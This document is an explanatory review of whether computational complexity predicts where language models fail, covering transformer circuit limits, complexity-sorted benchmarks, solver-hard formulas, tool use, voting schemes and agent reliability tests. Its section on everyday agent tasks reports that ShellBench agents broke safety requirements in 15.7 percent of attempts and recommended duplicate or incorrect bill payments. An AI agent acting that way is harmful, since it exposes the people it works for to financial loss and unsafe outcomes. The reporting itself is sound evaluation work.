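A typing error can make a word problem harder for a language model without changing the calculation. Computational complexity measures only how much work the calculation takes, however the problem is worded. If it also predicted where models fail, testers could work out a model's limits on a task from the task's rules, before running any instances.

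### Sorting, subset sum and the complexity classes

Worst-case complexity describes how the computing time or memory needed to solve a problem's hardest instances grows with their size. A good program sorts n numbers in roughly n log n comparisons, which is under 700 for a list of 100. Subset sum is the problem of deciding whether some of the numbers in a list add up exactly to a target. A program that tries every selection has to check 2ⁿ of them, or about 10³⁰ for a list of 100.

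The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that a program can solve in polynomial time, which means that the running time stays below some fixed power of the input size n, such as n³. Sorting also takes polynomial time, although its output is a list rather than a yes or no. The class NP contains the yes-or-no problems for which a program can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. Subset sum is in NP because a program can check a selection of numbers by adding them up. It is also NP-complete, which means that a polynomial-time method for it would give one for every problem in NP. A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem in NP, whether or not its own solutions are easy to check. Finding the shortest tour of a set of cities is NP-hard, and nobody knows a quick way to confirm that a given tour is the shortest.

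No known method solves an NP-complete problem in polynomial time, and whether one exists is the question of P versus NP. Nobody has published an answer, though Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous*, describe rumours of unpublished AI results. In November 2026 Anthropic published a computer-checked proof of Valiant's conjecture, the algebraic counterpart of P versus NP. A Claude model found the proof, and NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* notes that it leaves P versus NP open. Such a proof does not change how often a language model gets a problem wrong.

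An NP-complete problem can also have very easy instances. *LLM Complexity* (Wu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives a sample subset-sum question with the list 96, 11, 82, 59, 54 and the target 302. The answer is the whole list. Even long lists are easy for a conventional program if the numbers are small, because it can keep a table of the totals reached so far. With 100 numbers below 100, the table has fewer than 10,000 entries, and filling it takes about a million steps. The known methods need an enormous search only when the list contains very large numbers.

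### Four meanings of difficulty

Researchers use the word "difficulty" for at least four different quantities.

| Meaning | What it describes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Growth over all sizes | A problem, at its worst | Sorting takes about n log n comparisons |
| Solver cost | One instance and one conventional program | A program fills a table of a million entries |
| Steps in the answer | What the solution must contain | Ten disks in the Tower of Hanoi take 1,023 moves |
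| Measured error rate | A model, a prompt and a set of instances | A model gets 30 percent of 20-bit parities wrong |

Different measures of a task's difficulty often disagree. The Tower of Hanoi has extremely long answers, but a simple rule gives every move. Parity has a one-digit answer however long the input is. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could solve a Tower of Hanoi that takes 31 moves but not a River Crossing puzzle that takes 11, so the number of steps in the answer did not match the error rate. Only testing models can show whether any of these measures predicts where they fail.

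### What a model can compute in one pass

The best argument that computational complexity predicts failure is that a language model does a limited amount of computation for each token it writes. If the computation a task needs grows quickly with its size, the model must either write more and more tokens, which gives it more chances to make an error, or answer without having done the necessary computation.

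Theorists have made this argument precise by comparing models with circuits. Almost all language models are transformers, networks that pass text through a fixed number of layers. Each layer can process all positions in the text at the same time. A circuit is a network of simple gates that turns input bits into an output bit. Its depth is the number of gates in the longest chain from an input to the output, which is how many operations must happen one after another.

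*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) explains that the two classes of circuits that matter most here are AC⁰ and TC⁰. In both, the depth stays constant as the input gets longer, while the number of gates may grow polynomially. AC⁰ allows only AND, OR and NOT gates. TC⁰ also allows majority gates, which output 1 if more than half of their inputs are 1.

In *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022), William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved that a circuit in TC⁰ can do whatever a transformer does in a single pass, without written steps. The result assumes that the number of bits used for each value grows only logarithmically with input length. Proofs of this kind replace each part of a layer with a small circuit and join these together. Because the number of layers is fixed, the depth of the combined circuit is fixed too. Attention averages over many tokens, and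 the circuit needs majority gates to reproduce this.

Some simple questions probably lie outside this limit. One is whether two points in a network are connected. The obvious method follows the links one after another, and the route can have nearly as many links as the network has points. *Let Me Think!* (2025) uses this as an example of a question that a transformer is thought unable to decide directly. Nobody has proved this, because whether TC⁰ is smaller than P is still an open question.

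### What written steps add

A model that writes intermediate steps can solve problems outside TC⁰, and the range of problems depends on how many steps it writes. The table lists the results Kolaitis and Sengupta collect for idealised transformers.

| Written steps for an input of length n | Problems the transformer can decide |
|---|---|
| About log n | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About n | All that take linear time, and none that need more than quadratic time |
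| Any polynomial in n | Exactly those in P |
| Unlimited | Everything a computer can decide |

The third row comes from *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), also by Merrill and Sabharwal. Their transformer imitates a simple computer that moves along a tape, reading and overwriting one symbol at a time. The transformer can't overwrite anything, so it writes down every action instead. To find the symbol at the computer's current position, it adds up all the moves so far, finds the last time the computer was there and reads what the computer wrote then.

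If P and NP differ, no transformer writing a polynomial number of steps can solve every instance of subset sum. No other polynomial-time program can either, so this limit is not specific to language models. The difference between what a transformer can compute in one pass and what it can compute over many written steps is more useful to a tester, because it gives a reason to expect that some tasks will need long chains of thought.

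### A test built on the theory

*RELIC* (Petty, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tests this expectation by giving a model a context-free grammar, a set of rules for replacing symbols, and asking whether the rules can produce a given string. Suppose the rules let S become A B, let A become C A or "t23", let C become "t30" or "t24", and let B become "t4". Starting from S, a series of replacements, called a derivation, can produce "t30 t24 t24 t23 t4". A model has to find one derivation to accept a string, but has to rule out every possible derivation to reject it.

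Standard programs need time proportional to G × ℓ³ to check whether a grammar with G rules generates a string of ℓ symbols. Petty and colleagues estimate that a transformer must write at least about G × ℓ¹·⁷ steps to be right in every case. Doubling the string's length should therefore more than triple the reasoning required.

Eight models were tested on 200 grammars, some with hundreds of rules, and on strings of up to 50 symbols. OpenAI's o3 did best, with 70 percent accuracy, where guessing would have given 50 percent. Accuracy fell steadily with the logarithm of the number of rules that combine symbols, and all models were near chance on grammars with almost 500 such rules. Accuracy also dropped quickly as the strings got longer, in most cases somewhere between 5 and 15 symbols.

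The amount of reasoning peaked at about a tenth of the token limit and then shrank, instead of more than tripling with each doubling of string length. Petty and colleagues had GPT-5 sort responses from the three GPT-4.1 models, whose reasoning is visible, by method. The models usually tried to derive short strings from the rules, but increasingly judged longer ones by superficial features. One response rejected a string for lacking a symbol that did not occur in the grammar.

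A drop in accuracy with size would fit almost any account of why models fail, so it does little to confirm the theory. The token counts are better evidence. The general method takes more steps on longer strings, so a model that writes less as strings get longer has probably stopped using it. The same inference applies to o3 and o4-mini, even though their reasoning is hidden. But grammar size alone didn't determine the results. Grammars of similar size varied considerably in difficulty, and the same ones were hard for most of the models.

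### Tests sorted by complexity class

Other researchers have compared different tasks and expected models to do worse on those from higher complexity classes. *NPHardEval* (2023), an early example, has three tasks from P, three that are NP-complete and three that are NP-hard. Each task has 100 questions at ten levels of difficulty. Each level's weight in the score equals its number, so a model that solves everything up to level 5 and nothing after that scores 15/55, or 0.27.

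The twelve models, now long obsolete, averaged 0.24 on the P tasks, 0.25 on the NP-complete tasks and 0.02 on the NP-hard tasks. Scores on the first two groups were nearly the same, although the most important boundary in complexity theory is supposed to separate them. The large drop came between the NP-complete and NP-hard tasks, where the form of the answer also changed. Two of the three NP-complete tasks ask yes-or-no questions, such as whether a salesman can visit every city within a given distance, while the NP-hard version asks for the shortest tour. The third NP-complete task, packing the most valuable items into a knapsack, also asks for a best solution, and only GPT-4 Turbo did well on it. Producing the best solution may have been harder for the models than answering yes or no.

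The instances were also far too small for the complexity classes to matter. The hardest yes-or-no colouring question had about 15 points and 24 links, and a conventional program can solve it almost instantly.

A newer benchmark, ChomskyBench, uses Noam Chomsky's 1950s hierarchy of formal languages. A formal language is a set of strings, and the hierarchy ranks languages by the kind of memory a machine needs to recognise them. Regular languages, at the bottom, need only a fixed amount. Parity belongs here, because the strings with an even number of 1s form a regular language. Context-free languages need a stack, from which the machine can read only the most recent item. Context-sensitive languages need memory in proportion to the length of the input, and at the top level there is no limit on memory.

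For *Evaluating the Formal Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models through Chomsky Hierarchy*, Dong, Xiao and colleagues (2026) wrote 115 tasks and tested twelve models on them. Many of the tasks ask a model to simulate a machine and report details such as the number of steps. The results don't support the paper's conclusion that performance is strictly ordered by the hierarchy. The table shows the percentage of tasks with every detail right for four of the models and the average for all twelve. It splits the context-free tasks by whether the machine ever has a choice of moves.

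| Model | Regular | Context-free, no choice | Context-free, with choice | Context-sensitive | Unlimited memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 33 | 21 | 29 | 25 | 22 |
| GPT-5 | 25 | 7 | 19 | 21 | 22 |
| Qwen3-235B | 42 | 21 | 19 | 14 | 13 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 6 | 18 | 22 | 9 | 10 |
| Average of all twelve | 22 | 13 | 16 | 10 | 11 |

Only Qwen3-235B did worse at each higher level of complexity. On average, the models did best on regular languages and worst on the top two levels, but this trend is rough, and each level has fewer than 30 tasks, so one task changes a score by more than three percentage points. DeepSeek-V3.1 did worst on regular languages, the simplest kind. Bad luck doesn't explain this, because when Dong and colleagues gave it 32 attempts per task, it solved only 14 percent of the regular tasks at least once, compared with 65 percent of the context-free tasks with choice.

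Some of the errors may come from the tasks themselves. In the one example that Dong and colleagues print, two different rules apply to the same machine state and symbol. The checker chooses between them using the rest of the tape and the machine's earlier moves, which are not part of the formal rules. A task like this is not fully specified, so a model can count the steps differently without making a mistake. Dong and colleagues also list the example under context-sensitive languages, although the even-length palindromes it recognises form a context-free language.

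The result was clearer on the tests with longer inputs, where accuracy fell for all the models. Dong and colleagues also compared partial scores with the time a conventional program needed for each task. When the program took longer, all ten models in this comparison did worse on the context-free tasks with choice, but eight of the ten did better on the regular tasks. The program always finished in under a millisecond, so some of these differences may be noise.

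### What the theory leaves open at small sizes

Parity shows most clearly how little the circuit results explain actual errors. GPT-5.2 got the parity of 11000 wrong, although parity lies within TC⁰, the limit on what a single pass can compute. For a five-bit string, a circuit can use five majority gates, each with some fixed extra inputs, to test whether there are at least one, two, three, four or five 1s. The number of 1s is odd if it is at least one but not at least two, at least three but not at least four, or five. The whole circuit takes ten gates, apart from the fixed inputs, and no chain of gates is longer than four. Longer strings need more gates, but the longest chain stays at four.

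If the transformer's numbers have a fixed precision, as they do in practice, the theoretical limit for one pass shrinks from TC⁰ to AC⁰, which does not include parity, so a real model can't find the parity of arbitrarily long strings in a single pass. But this doesn't explain a failure at length five either, because there are only 62 strings of up to five bits, and even an AC⁰ circuit can store the right answer for each one.

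Complexity classes describe what happens as inputs grow without limit, so they don't restrict what a model can do at any particular input size. They also describe what a transformer could compute with some setting of its parameters, which training may never find. A model must therefore fail at a task outside its complexity class once the inputs are large enough, but it may also fail at tasks within that class. Kolaitis and Sengupta describe relating these results to the behaviour of real, trained models as a central challenge.

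### Formulas that are hard for a solver

Solver time looks more promising, because it applies to individual instances of any size. Verma (2026), in *Solver-Hard Is Not Model-Hard*, tested whether models fail more often on logical formulas that take a conventional solver longer. The usual tests use random formulas, in which solver time changes together with the number of clauses per variable, so an effect of that ratio on a model could be mistaken for an effect of solver time. Verma therefore needed two kinds of formula that look alike but differ greatly in solver time.

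Both kinds start from a network. Each link is a variable that can be on or off, and each point has a rule that either an odd or an even number of its links must be on. If three points are all joined to one another and each needs an odd number, the rules contradict each other, because adding the three points' counts of "on" links counts each such link twice and must give an even total, but three odd numbers add up to an odd number. Verma's formulas are larger versions of this contradiction.

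A person who notices the double counting can reject any of these formulas at once. The solvers in the study have to combine clauses step by step, and the number of steps they need depends heavily on the shape of the network. In a ladder, made of two rails joined by rungs, a solver can work from one end to the other with only a few links connecting the finished part to the rest. An expander is a network with no such narrow places, so many links run between its large parts however a solver divides it. The shortest step-by-step proof of the contradiction grows polynomially for ladders but exponentially for expanders.

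Verma measured how hard formulas were to solve by counting the dead ends that the solver Glucose reached. Glucose reached about three times as many dead ends on expander formulas with 12 variables as on ladder formulas of similar size, and 51 times as many on those with 60 variables. The expanders were also harder for five other solvers. Both kinds of formula had nearly the same number of clauses per variable, and no clause had more than three variables.

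Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3 then had to say whether formulas with 12 to 30 variables could be satisfied. The second column below gives Glucose's median number of dead ends at about 24 variables, and the other columns give the percentage of correct verdicts. Verma counted missing verdicts, which were common only for Mistral, as errors.

| Formulas | Dead ends | Llama 3.3 | Llama 4 | Mistral Large 3 |
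|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expander, contradictory | 113 | 18 | 53 | 30 |
| Ladder, contradictory | 33 | 38 | 22 | 47 |
| Random, contradictory | 11 | 27 | 0 | 2 |
| Random, satisfiable | 2.5 | 92 | 100 | 38 |

If a formula's difficulty for a solver predicted model errors, all three models should have done better on ladders. Llama 3.3 did better by 20 percentage points and Mistral by 17, but Llama 4 did worse by 32. Across the three models combined, the difference was less than two points. Among the contradictory formulas, the random ones were the easiest for Glucose but the hardest for Llama 4 and Mistral.

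The scores may partly reflect a preference for one answer. Llama 4 got every satisfiable random formula right and every contradictory one wrong, as it would if it called every random formula satisfiable. All ladder and expander formulas are contradictory, so the gaps between their scores show only which kind a model called contradictory more often, not whether it found a contradiction.

A second experiment supports this suspicion. Verma used five formulas stating that every pigeon has its own hole, although there is one fewer hole than pigeons. Llama 3.3 correctly called all five contradictory in their standard form. Verma then made 15 new versions of each by renaming the variables and shuffling the clauses, which changes neither the answer nor the length of the shortest proof. Llama 3.3's accuracy dropped from 100 percent to under 7 percent. Llama 4 had got all five standard versions wrong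 and did hardly any better on the new ones. Llama 3.3 had probably responded to the familiar layout, though not to the layout alone. It wrongly called 19 percent of satisfiable formulas with a similar layout contradictory, compared with 2 percent of random satisfiable ones.

Verma's results are good evidence against assuming that formulas that are harder for solvers are also harder for models, but they cover a narrow range. None of the three models is a reasoning model. The factor of 51 applies to formulas with about 60 variables, while most of the formulas used to test the models were in the range where the ratio was only 3 or 4. Verma avoided larger formulas because accuracy would have been too low to compare. A yes-or-no verdict is also a weak test, and a model that had to produce a proof might well have more trouble with expanders.

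Verma also tested whether models write more when a formula is harder for a solver. None of the three models above wrote significantly more for expanders than for ladders. Nemotron 3 Ultra, a reasoning model, wrote more for ladders, with a median of about 10,000 tokens compared with 8,400 for expanders among the answers that stayed within the token limit. It showed no significant difference in a further test with larger formulas and twice the token limit. Nemotron used up the smaller limit in all 28 attempts that gave a verdict on the random contradictory formulas, which were the easiest contradictory ones for Glucose.

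### Accuracy at different token budgets

Wu and colleagues compared worst-case complexity with the number of tokens models write. They used twelve standard tasks, from sorting to subset sum, with lists of 10 to 100 items and 32 instances of each size. They tested five open models from the Nemotron, gpt-oss and Qwen families, without tools. The rank correlation between a task's worst-case time and the length of the output ranged from 0.01 to 0.21 across the models. The table shows seven of the tasks.

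| Task | Worst-case time | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Find four numbers with a given sum | n³ | 1,968 |
| Subset sum | 2ⁿ | 3,508 |
| Find the largest sum of neighbouring numbers | n | 4,411 |
| Sorting | n log n | 5,466 |
| Find the longest common subsequence of two strings | n² for equal lengths | 10,505 |
| Find four numbers whose sum is closest to a target | n³ | 10,926 |
| Fill a knapsack of capacity W | nW | 12,421 |

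Sorting took more tokens than subset sum, although its worst-case running time is far lower. At a list length of 80, the largest Nemotron model also needed a larger budget to solve half of the sorting problems than to solve half of the subset-sum problems. Wu and colleagues suggest that sorting takes more tokens because the answer is long and every item must be in the right place, while a model can often find a suitable subset by looking at a few numbers.

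The instances were probably much easier than the worst case. A list of 100 numbers contains nearly four million groups of four. If the numbers lie between 1 and 200, as in the printed samples, those groups have fewer than 800 possible sums, so a typical target has thousands of solutions and a model can stop at the first one it finds. Finding the closest sum is harder because the generator ensures that no group adds up to the target, and a model can't easily tell whether it has found the best one. The two tasks have the same worst-case complexity, but finding the closest sum took more than five times as many tokens.

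A link could still exist despite the low correlations. With only twelve tasks, a measured correlation of 0.21 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.7. Using five models doesn't narrow that range much, because they were all tested on the same twelve tasks. The data do, however, rule out a close match between worst-case time and token use.

Wu and colleagues propose a measure of their own, LLM Complexity. They have the model reason for 16,000 tokens, asking it to continue if it stops early. They then cut the text off at various budgets from 1,000 tokens upwards and ask for an answer each time. This gives a curve of accuracy against budget b. The measure is

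C = 1 − (area under the curve of accuracy against log b) / (log 16,000 − log 1,000).

C ranges from 0 for a model that is always right to 1 for a model that is never right. If a model's accuracy jumps from 0 to 1 at 4,000 tokens, the area is log 16,000 − log 4,000, which is log 4. The denominator is log 16, which is twice log 4, so C is 0.5. The logarithms give each doubling of the budget equal weight. Without them, the same jump would give 0.2, because the budgets from 4,000 to 16,000 make up four fifths of the range. A task that needs 20,000 tokens gets a C of 1, the same as a task the model can't do at all.

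Models ranked the tasks similarly by this measure, with an average correlation of 0.83 between pairs of models. Counting tokens gave 0.84, so agreement between models is not a strong reason to prefer the new measure. The new measure was less sensitive than token counting to changes in the prompt, and it gave much more consistent rankings on nine tasks about tax rules, baggage fees and basketball transfers. On 200 mathematics problems, it was almost unrelated to labels meant to reflect how hard people find them.

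The length of the correct answer predicted LLM Complexity better than worst-case time did. Across the four models for which Wu and colleagues report both correlations, the average was 0.60 for answer length and 0.28 for worst-case time. Of the meanings of difficulty above, the number of steps in the answer therefore best matched the measured results, although this comparison uses the same small set of tasks.

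### What complexity can still predict

Complexity is a reasonable guide to trends within one task. If larger instances need more work and everything else stays the same, models should become less accurate, as they did in Petty and colleagues' grammar test and in Dong and colleagues' tests with longer inputs. Wu and colleagues found the same on tasks that scored high on their measure, but size made little difference on the easier tasks. The tester also has to check that the larger instances a generator produces need more work. For example, longer lists contain more groups of four numbers with the right sum, so that task could become easier as the lists grow.

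Complexity can also help identify inputs that are too large for a model to work through. Petty and colleagues' lower bound implies about 5,000 written steps for a grammar with 100 rules and a string of 10 symbols, and about 390,000 for 500 rules and 50 symbols. Dong and colleagues give o3's output limit as 100,000 tokens. The step counts are rough because the theory ignores constant factors, but they suggest that a model working without tools may have to look for a shortcut or guess on the largest instances. This casts doubt on Petty and colleagues' view that models give up on problems they could solve with a better strategy. That view is more plausible for strings of 5 to 15 symbols, where accuracy was already falling and a full derivation should often have fitted within the limit.

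## Whether tools and checks remove the failures, and whether scores predict practical reliability

A calculator can multiply 127 by 82 exactly with very little computation, so nobody needs a language model to do it. The same is true of every task that a conventional program can solve, from parity to the Tower of Hanoi. If a model can call such a program, its errors without one may matter little in practice.

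A tool removes errors in carrying out a calculation, but the model still has to recognise when the tool is needed, translate the problem into code or a query, and use the result correctly. How much a tool helps depends on which step was going wrong. In Guo, Wu and Yiu's swap puzzles, a solver helped every model a great deal because almost all the difficulty lay in finding the moves. In a school word problem, the arithmetic is easy and the hard part is working out what to calculate.

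### Code on varied word problems

*Reasoning, Code, or Both?* compared three ways of solving the GSM-Symbolic problems with Claude Haiku 4.5. The model reasoned in words, wrote one Python program, or wrote code a step at a time, seeing each result before continuing. The last two columns show how many of the 1,000 pairs had a different outcome when the problem was altered.

| Method | Original | Altered | Right to wrong | Wrong to right |
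|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning in words | 97.9% | 96.6% | 18 | 5 |
| One program | 97.2% | 95.5% | 31 | 14 |
| Code step by step | 96.4% | 95.0% | 25 | 11 |

Code did slightly worse on both versions, but the differences in stability could easily be due to chance (p = 0.096). Even that p-value overstates the evidence, because it was calculated as if the 1,000 pairs were independent, when they come from 100 original problems, each appearing about ten times.

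The individual errors are more informative. In one problem, Mike has three pen pals who each send him two five-page letters a week. He answers each letter with one of the same length and takes six minutes per page, so he spends three hours a week writing 30 pages. When the model coded step by step, it answered six hours all eight times the original problem came up, apparently because it counted the letters Mike received as well as those he wrote. Python did the multiplication correctly each time and the model used the output, but it had translated the problem into code wrongly. It got the problem right every time when it reasoned in words or wrote a single program.

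On another problem, all three methods failed every time, which the study attributes to the model's poor understanding. Pat has a flower bed 111 feet long, and her plants grow 12 inches wide and need 1.5 feet between them. She owns 17 plants and buys the rest at $6 each. The recorded answer, $342, comes from dividing 111 by 1.5, which ignores the width of the plants. If each plant takes up a foot in addition to the gap, the bed holds 44 or 45 plants, depending on whether the last one needs a gap after it. Pat then pays $162 or $168, and the model's usual answer was about 162. The question is probably at fault, so no tool could have prevented the failure.

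Tasks that need several tools leave more room for mistakes in choosing and using them. *Actions, Not Words* (2025), from the data company Scale, presents MCP-Atlas, a set of 1,000 such tasks. In one, the model has to look up and compare four companies' IPO prices. GPT-5 scored highest, at 44.5 percent. Errors in finding or calling tools made up between a third and a half of the failures, depending on the model. Misunderstanding the task was the next most common cause, and logical errors were rare. Three months later, Scale's *Open-Sourcing MCP-Atlas* reported a top score of 62.3 percent, for Claude Opus 4.5. Both models are now old, so their scores are weak evidence about current systems, but the breakdown of failures supports the idea that tools shift the errors to other steps.

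### Checking moves instead of solving the puzzle

A program can also check a model's work without doing the work itself. *Pencil Puzzle Bench* (Waugh, 2026) measured how much this helps on 300 logic puzzles of 20 varieties, including Sudoku. In one mode, the model had to write out the whole solution in a single answer. In the other, it made moves on a board and could run a program at any time to check whether the board broke a rule. The program reported which rule was broken and where. The table shows results on puzzles that the model attempted in both modes.

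| Model | Puzzles | Single answer | With checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, highest reasoning setting | 84 | 20.2% | 56.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, extended reasoning | 84 | 28.6% | 33.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, no extended reasoning | 30 | 0% | 30.0% |

The benefit varied widely, and GPT-5.2 with reasoning switched off solved none of its 30 puzzles even with checks. The comparison can't separate the effect of feedback from that of extra work. Across all models, the median attempt with checks took 29 turns and 17 minutes, and the longest took 1,221 turns. A fairer test would give the model the same amount of time without feedback.

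Server problems also make the scores harder to compare. At the highest setting, 35 percent of GPT-5.2's single-answer requests ended without a response, and Waugh counted them as failures. Many of its attempts with checks also broke off, so it is unclear which mode's score was lowered more. Waugh ran each test only once, so the small gain for Claude Opus 4.6 with extended reasoning, from 24 puzzles to 28, may be noise.

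Even with checks, the best model failed on 44 percent of the puzzles, while a conventional solver had found the unique solution to every one. The checker only flags wrong steps in the model's search, whereas a solver makes that search unnecessary.

### A million moves without an error

The reasoning models of 2025 usually failed the Tower of Hanoi at around eight disks. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues solved it with 20 disks, which takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. They used gpt-4.1-mini, a small non-reasoning model from OpenAI, and gave it no solver.

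They split the task into single moves and made a separate request for each. The prompt contained a strategy, the current position and the previous move, and the model had to return the next move and the new position. The model never saw the earlier history, so it couldn't be misled by a long text or its own old mistakes. For every move, the program collected answers until one had three more votes than any other. It discarded responses that were longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, because such responses were wrong more often.

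To see why a small lead is enough, suppose the model gives the right answer with probability p and otherwise always gives the same wrong answer, independently each time. Take any series of votes that ends with the right answer ahead by k. If it contains w wrong votes, it contains w + k right ones, so its probability is pʷ⁺ᵏ(1 − p)ʷ. Swapping every vote produces a series that ends with the wrong answer ahead by k, with probability pʷ(1 − p)ʷ⁺ᵏ. Dividing the second probability by the first gives ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ, whatever w is. Every series that the right answer wins has one such mirror image, so the odds that the wrong answer wins the vote are ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ to 1. The chance of getting all s steps right is then

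P(perfect run) = (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)⁻ˢ.

With p = 0.99, the fraction (1 − p)/p is 1/99. The table applies the formula to the 20-disk puzzle.

| Lead required | Odds of a wrong result at one step | Expected wrong steps | Chance of a perfect run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 to 99 | About 10,500 | Practically zero |
| 2 | 1 to 9,801 | 107 | Practically zero |
| 3 | 1 to 970,299 | 1.1 | 34% |
| 4 | 1 to 96,059,601 | 0.01 | 99% |

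Raising the lead by one adds only about one request per step, but it allows runs 99 times as long at the same reliability. The error rate of gpt-4.1-mini was much lower than 1 percent, on the order of one in a thousand for responses of normal length. At that rate, a lead of three gives a 99.9 percent chance of a perfect run.

The experiment is strong evidence that a model can carry out a very long Tower of Hanoi solution if something corrects its errors. It doesn't show that the model could have planned the solution, because Meyerson and colleagues supplied the strategy and divided up the work. They concede that a short program solves the puzzle, but they chose it because all million steps have to be right and they could work out the correct answer to each.

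### Steps that voting can't correct

Voting works only if the model is more likely to give the right answer than any particular wrong one. If it usually makes the same mistake, requiring a larger lead makes the wrong answer more likely to win. Suppose the model gets a step right 40 percent of the time and otherwise gives the same wrong answer. If the first answer to lead by k votes wins, the odds that the wrong answer wins are 1.5ᵏ to 1. The wrong answer wins 60 percent of the time when the required lead is one vote, 77 percent when it is three, and 98 percent when it is ten.

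The average error rate would not reveal such a step, because one bad step among 1,048,575 adds less than a millionth to it. Before the full run, Meyerson and colleagues tested gpt-4.1-mini twice on 10,000 random steps and found none that it got wrong both times. That is encouraging, but a sample of that size has a 99 percent chance of missing any particular step.

The errors in the full run were not independent. A few steps had much higher error rates than the rest for no apparent reason, and one took 18 rounds of voting. When the program accepted long responses and repaired badly formatted ones, the first two votes were both wrong on many more steps than expected if errors were independent. Discarding those responses reduced the problem. Voting also often failed on the hardest moves in Pushkin and Abbé's Checker Jumping tests because the errors were not independent.

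Testers therefore have to look for reliable failures separately, by repeating individual steps and varying their structure. Meyerson and colleagues suggest that rephrasing the prompt between votes may fix failures that depend on the wording. A checker is a better remedy where one exists. If a model gets a step right only one time in ten, voting will probably choose a wrong answer, but if a program can recognise the right answer, the model needs to produce it only once. The chance of at least one right answer in 22 independent attempts is 1 − 0.9²², or about 90 percent.

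### Predicting results on new tasks

Much practical work has no checker, so users want to know in advance where a model will fail. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, tried to predict this for individual questions. They defined 18 scales for what a question demands, such as logical reasoning, attention, knowledge of the natural sciences and the time a competent person would need. Each scale runs from 0 (no demand) to 5 and above.

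GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 63 tasks on these scales and on how hard the answer is to guess. On a sample of the questions, its ratings agreed well with those of five people. For each of 15 language models, Zhou and colleagues then trained a small statistical program to predict from a question's 19 ratings whether the model would answer correctly. For comparison, they trained a version of Meta's Llama model to make the same prediction from the text of the question.

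They scored the predictions by AUROC, which is the probability that the predictor gives a higher chance of success to a randomly chosen question the model got right than to a randomly chosen question it got wrong. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The averages below give more weight to the more accurate models.

| What the predictor had not seen | Using the 19 ratings | Using the text |
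|---|---|---|
| The questions | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| The tasks | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| The benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.69 |

The ratings carried over to unfamiliar material better than the text did, but they still lost much of their predictive power on new benchmarks. The loss was greater for reasoning models. The figure for OpenAI's o1 fell from 0.85 on new questions to 0.71 on new benchmarks, while GPT-4o's fell from 0.88 to 0.83. Zhou and colleagues think the main reasons are that their 20 benchmarks cover too few combinations of demands and contain too few very hard questions.

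*Nature* published the study in 2026. The ADeLe Team gives nearly the same figures for the *Nature* version on new questions and new tasks, and notes that much stronger models and agents have appeared since. Microsoft's *ADeLe* says the method predicts performance on new tasks with about 88 percent accuracy for models such as GPT-4o. That number seems to be the AUROC of 0.88 for predicting GPT-4o's performance on tasks the predictor had already seen. AUROC is not the percentage of predictions that are correct, and on unseen tasks it was 0.85.

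The study shows that results on a broad set of questions can help predict results on another set. It offers less support for predicting practical failures from a few puzzles, because the predictor needed thousands of varied questions and forecast answers to test questions, not long jobs with tools. The predictor also can't forecast isolated errors. For example, 126 × 82 and 127 × 82 would presumably have identical ratings, but GPT-5.2 got only 127 × 82 wrong.

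### Everyday tasks, several times over

Help Net Security's *macOS is becoming a proving ground for AI agents* (2026) describes MacAgentBench, which has 676 practical tasks on Apple computers, such as finding a version number and then setting a reminder. A script checks the outcome by inspecting the state of the computer afterwards. The best combination of model and software completed 85.2 percent of the tasks at least once in four attempts, but only 58.6 percent all four times.

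In four attempts per task, 58.6 percent of the tasks succeeded every time, about 15 percent failed every time, and another 27 percent had mixed results. If every task had the same chance of success, the first figure would imply a success rate of 87.5 percent per attempt, and nearly every task would succeed at least once. AI systems therefore seem to fail reliably on some practical tasks and occasionally on others, although four attempts are too few to show that a particular task always fails.

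The results also depended heavily on prepared tools. On tasks that matched a ready-made recipe in the agent software OpenClaw, Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 89.4 percent of the time, while an agent using only screenshots, mouse and keyboard succeeded 55.9 percent of the time. On tasks without a recipe, OpenClaw's advantage disappeared.

*ShellBench* (2026) covers messier personal tasks involving emails, calendars, receipts, outdated information and phishing attempts. According to UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts*, which summarizes a TechCrunch report, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored highest but completed fewer than half of the tasks in all three identical runs. The agents broke at least one safety requirement in 15.7 percent of all attempts.

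These results resemble those of Humanity's First Exam, where systems were also much less likely to succeed consistently than to succeed once, but the causes may be different. In one ShellBench task, agents failed to allow for picking up a child from school in 79.5 percent of cases. A fully specified task would have stated that requirement, so it couldn't have revealed this failure. In another task, agents recommended duplicate or incorrect bill payments in 40.3 percent of cases. They may have matched the records badly, which a fully specified task could test, or never thought to check whether someone had already paid.

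The software around the model also changes the result. Meta's Muse Wonder Full scored 56 percent in an environment called Pi and 38.1 percent in Claude Code. GPT-6 Astra beat Claude Fable 5.2 in Pi but lost to it in Claude Code, a kind of reversal that a score for the model alone can't predict.

Reliability may not even carry over between practical tasks. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) argues that accuracy alone doesn't show whether agents behave consistently and fail predictably. According to Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, an agent can be reliable at open-ended reasoning but struggle with structured customer service, or the reverse. If reliability on one practical task is a poor predictor of reliability on another, a parity test is unlikely to predict both well.

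### What a direct test of prediction would need

Testers would have to measure the same models on both fully specified and practical tasks, with repeated runs and the same surrounding software. They should choose the fully specified tasks and publish their predictions before running the practical tasks. Otherwise they could search through dozens of puzzles and report the one whose results happen to match.

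The predictions would also have to be more accurate than those from a general capability score, since stronger models tend to do better on almost everything. The closest existing result, Dai and Fan's correlation between counting and METR's time horizon, does not settle whether they would be.

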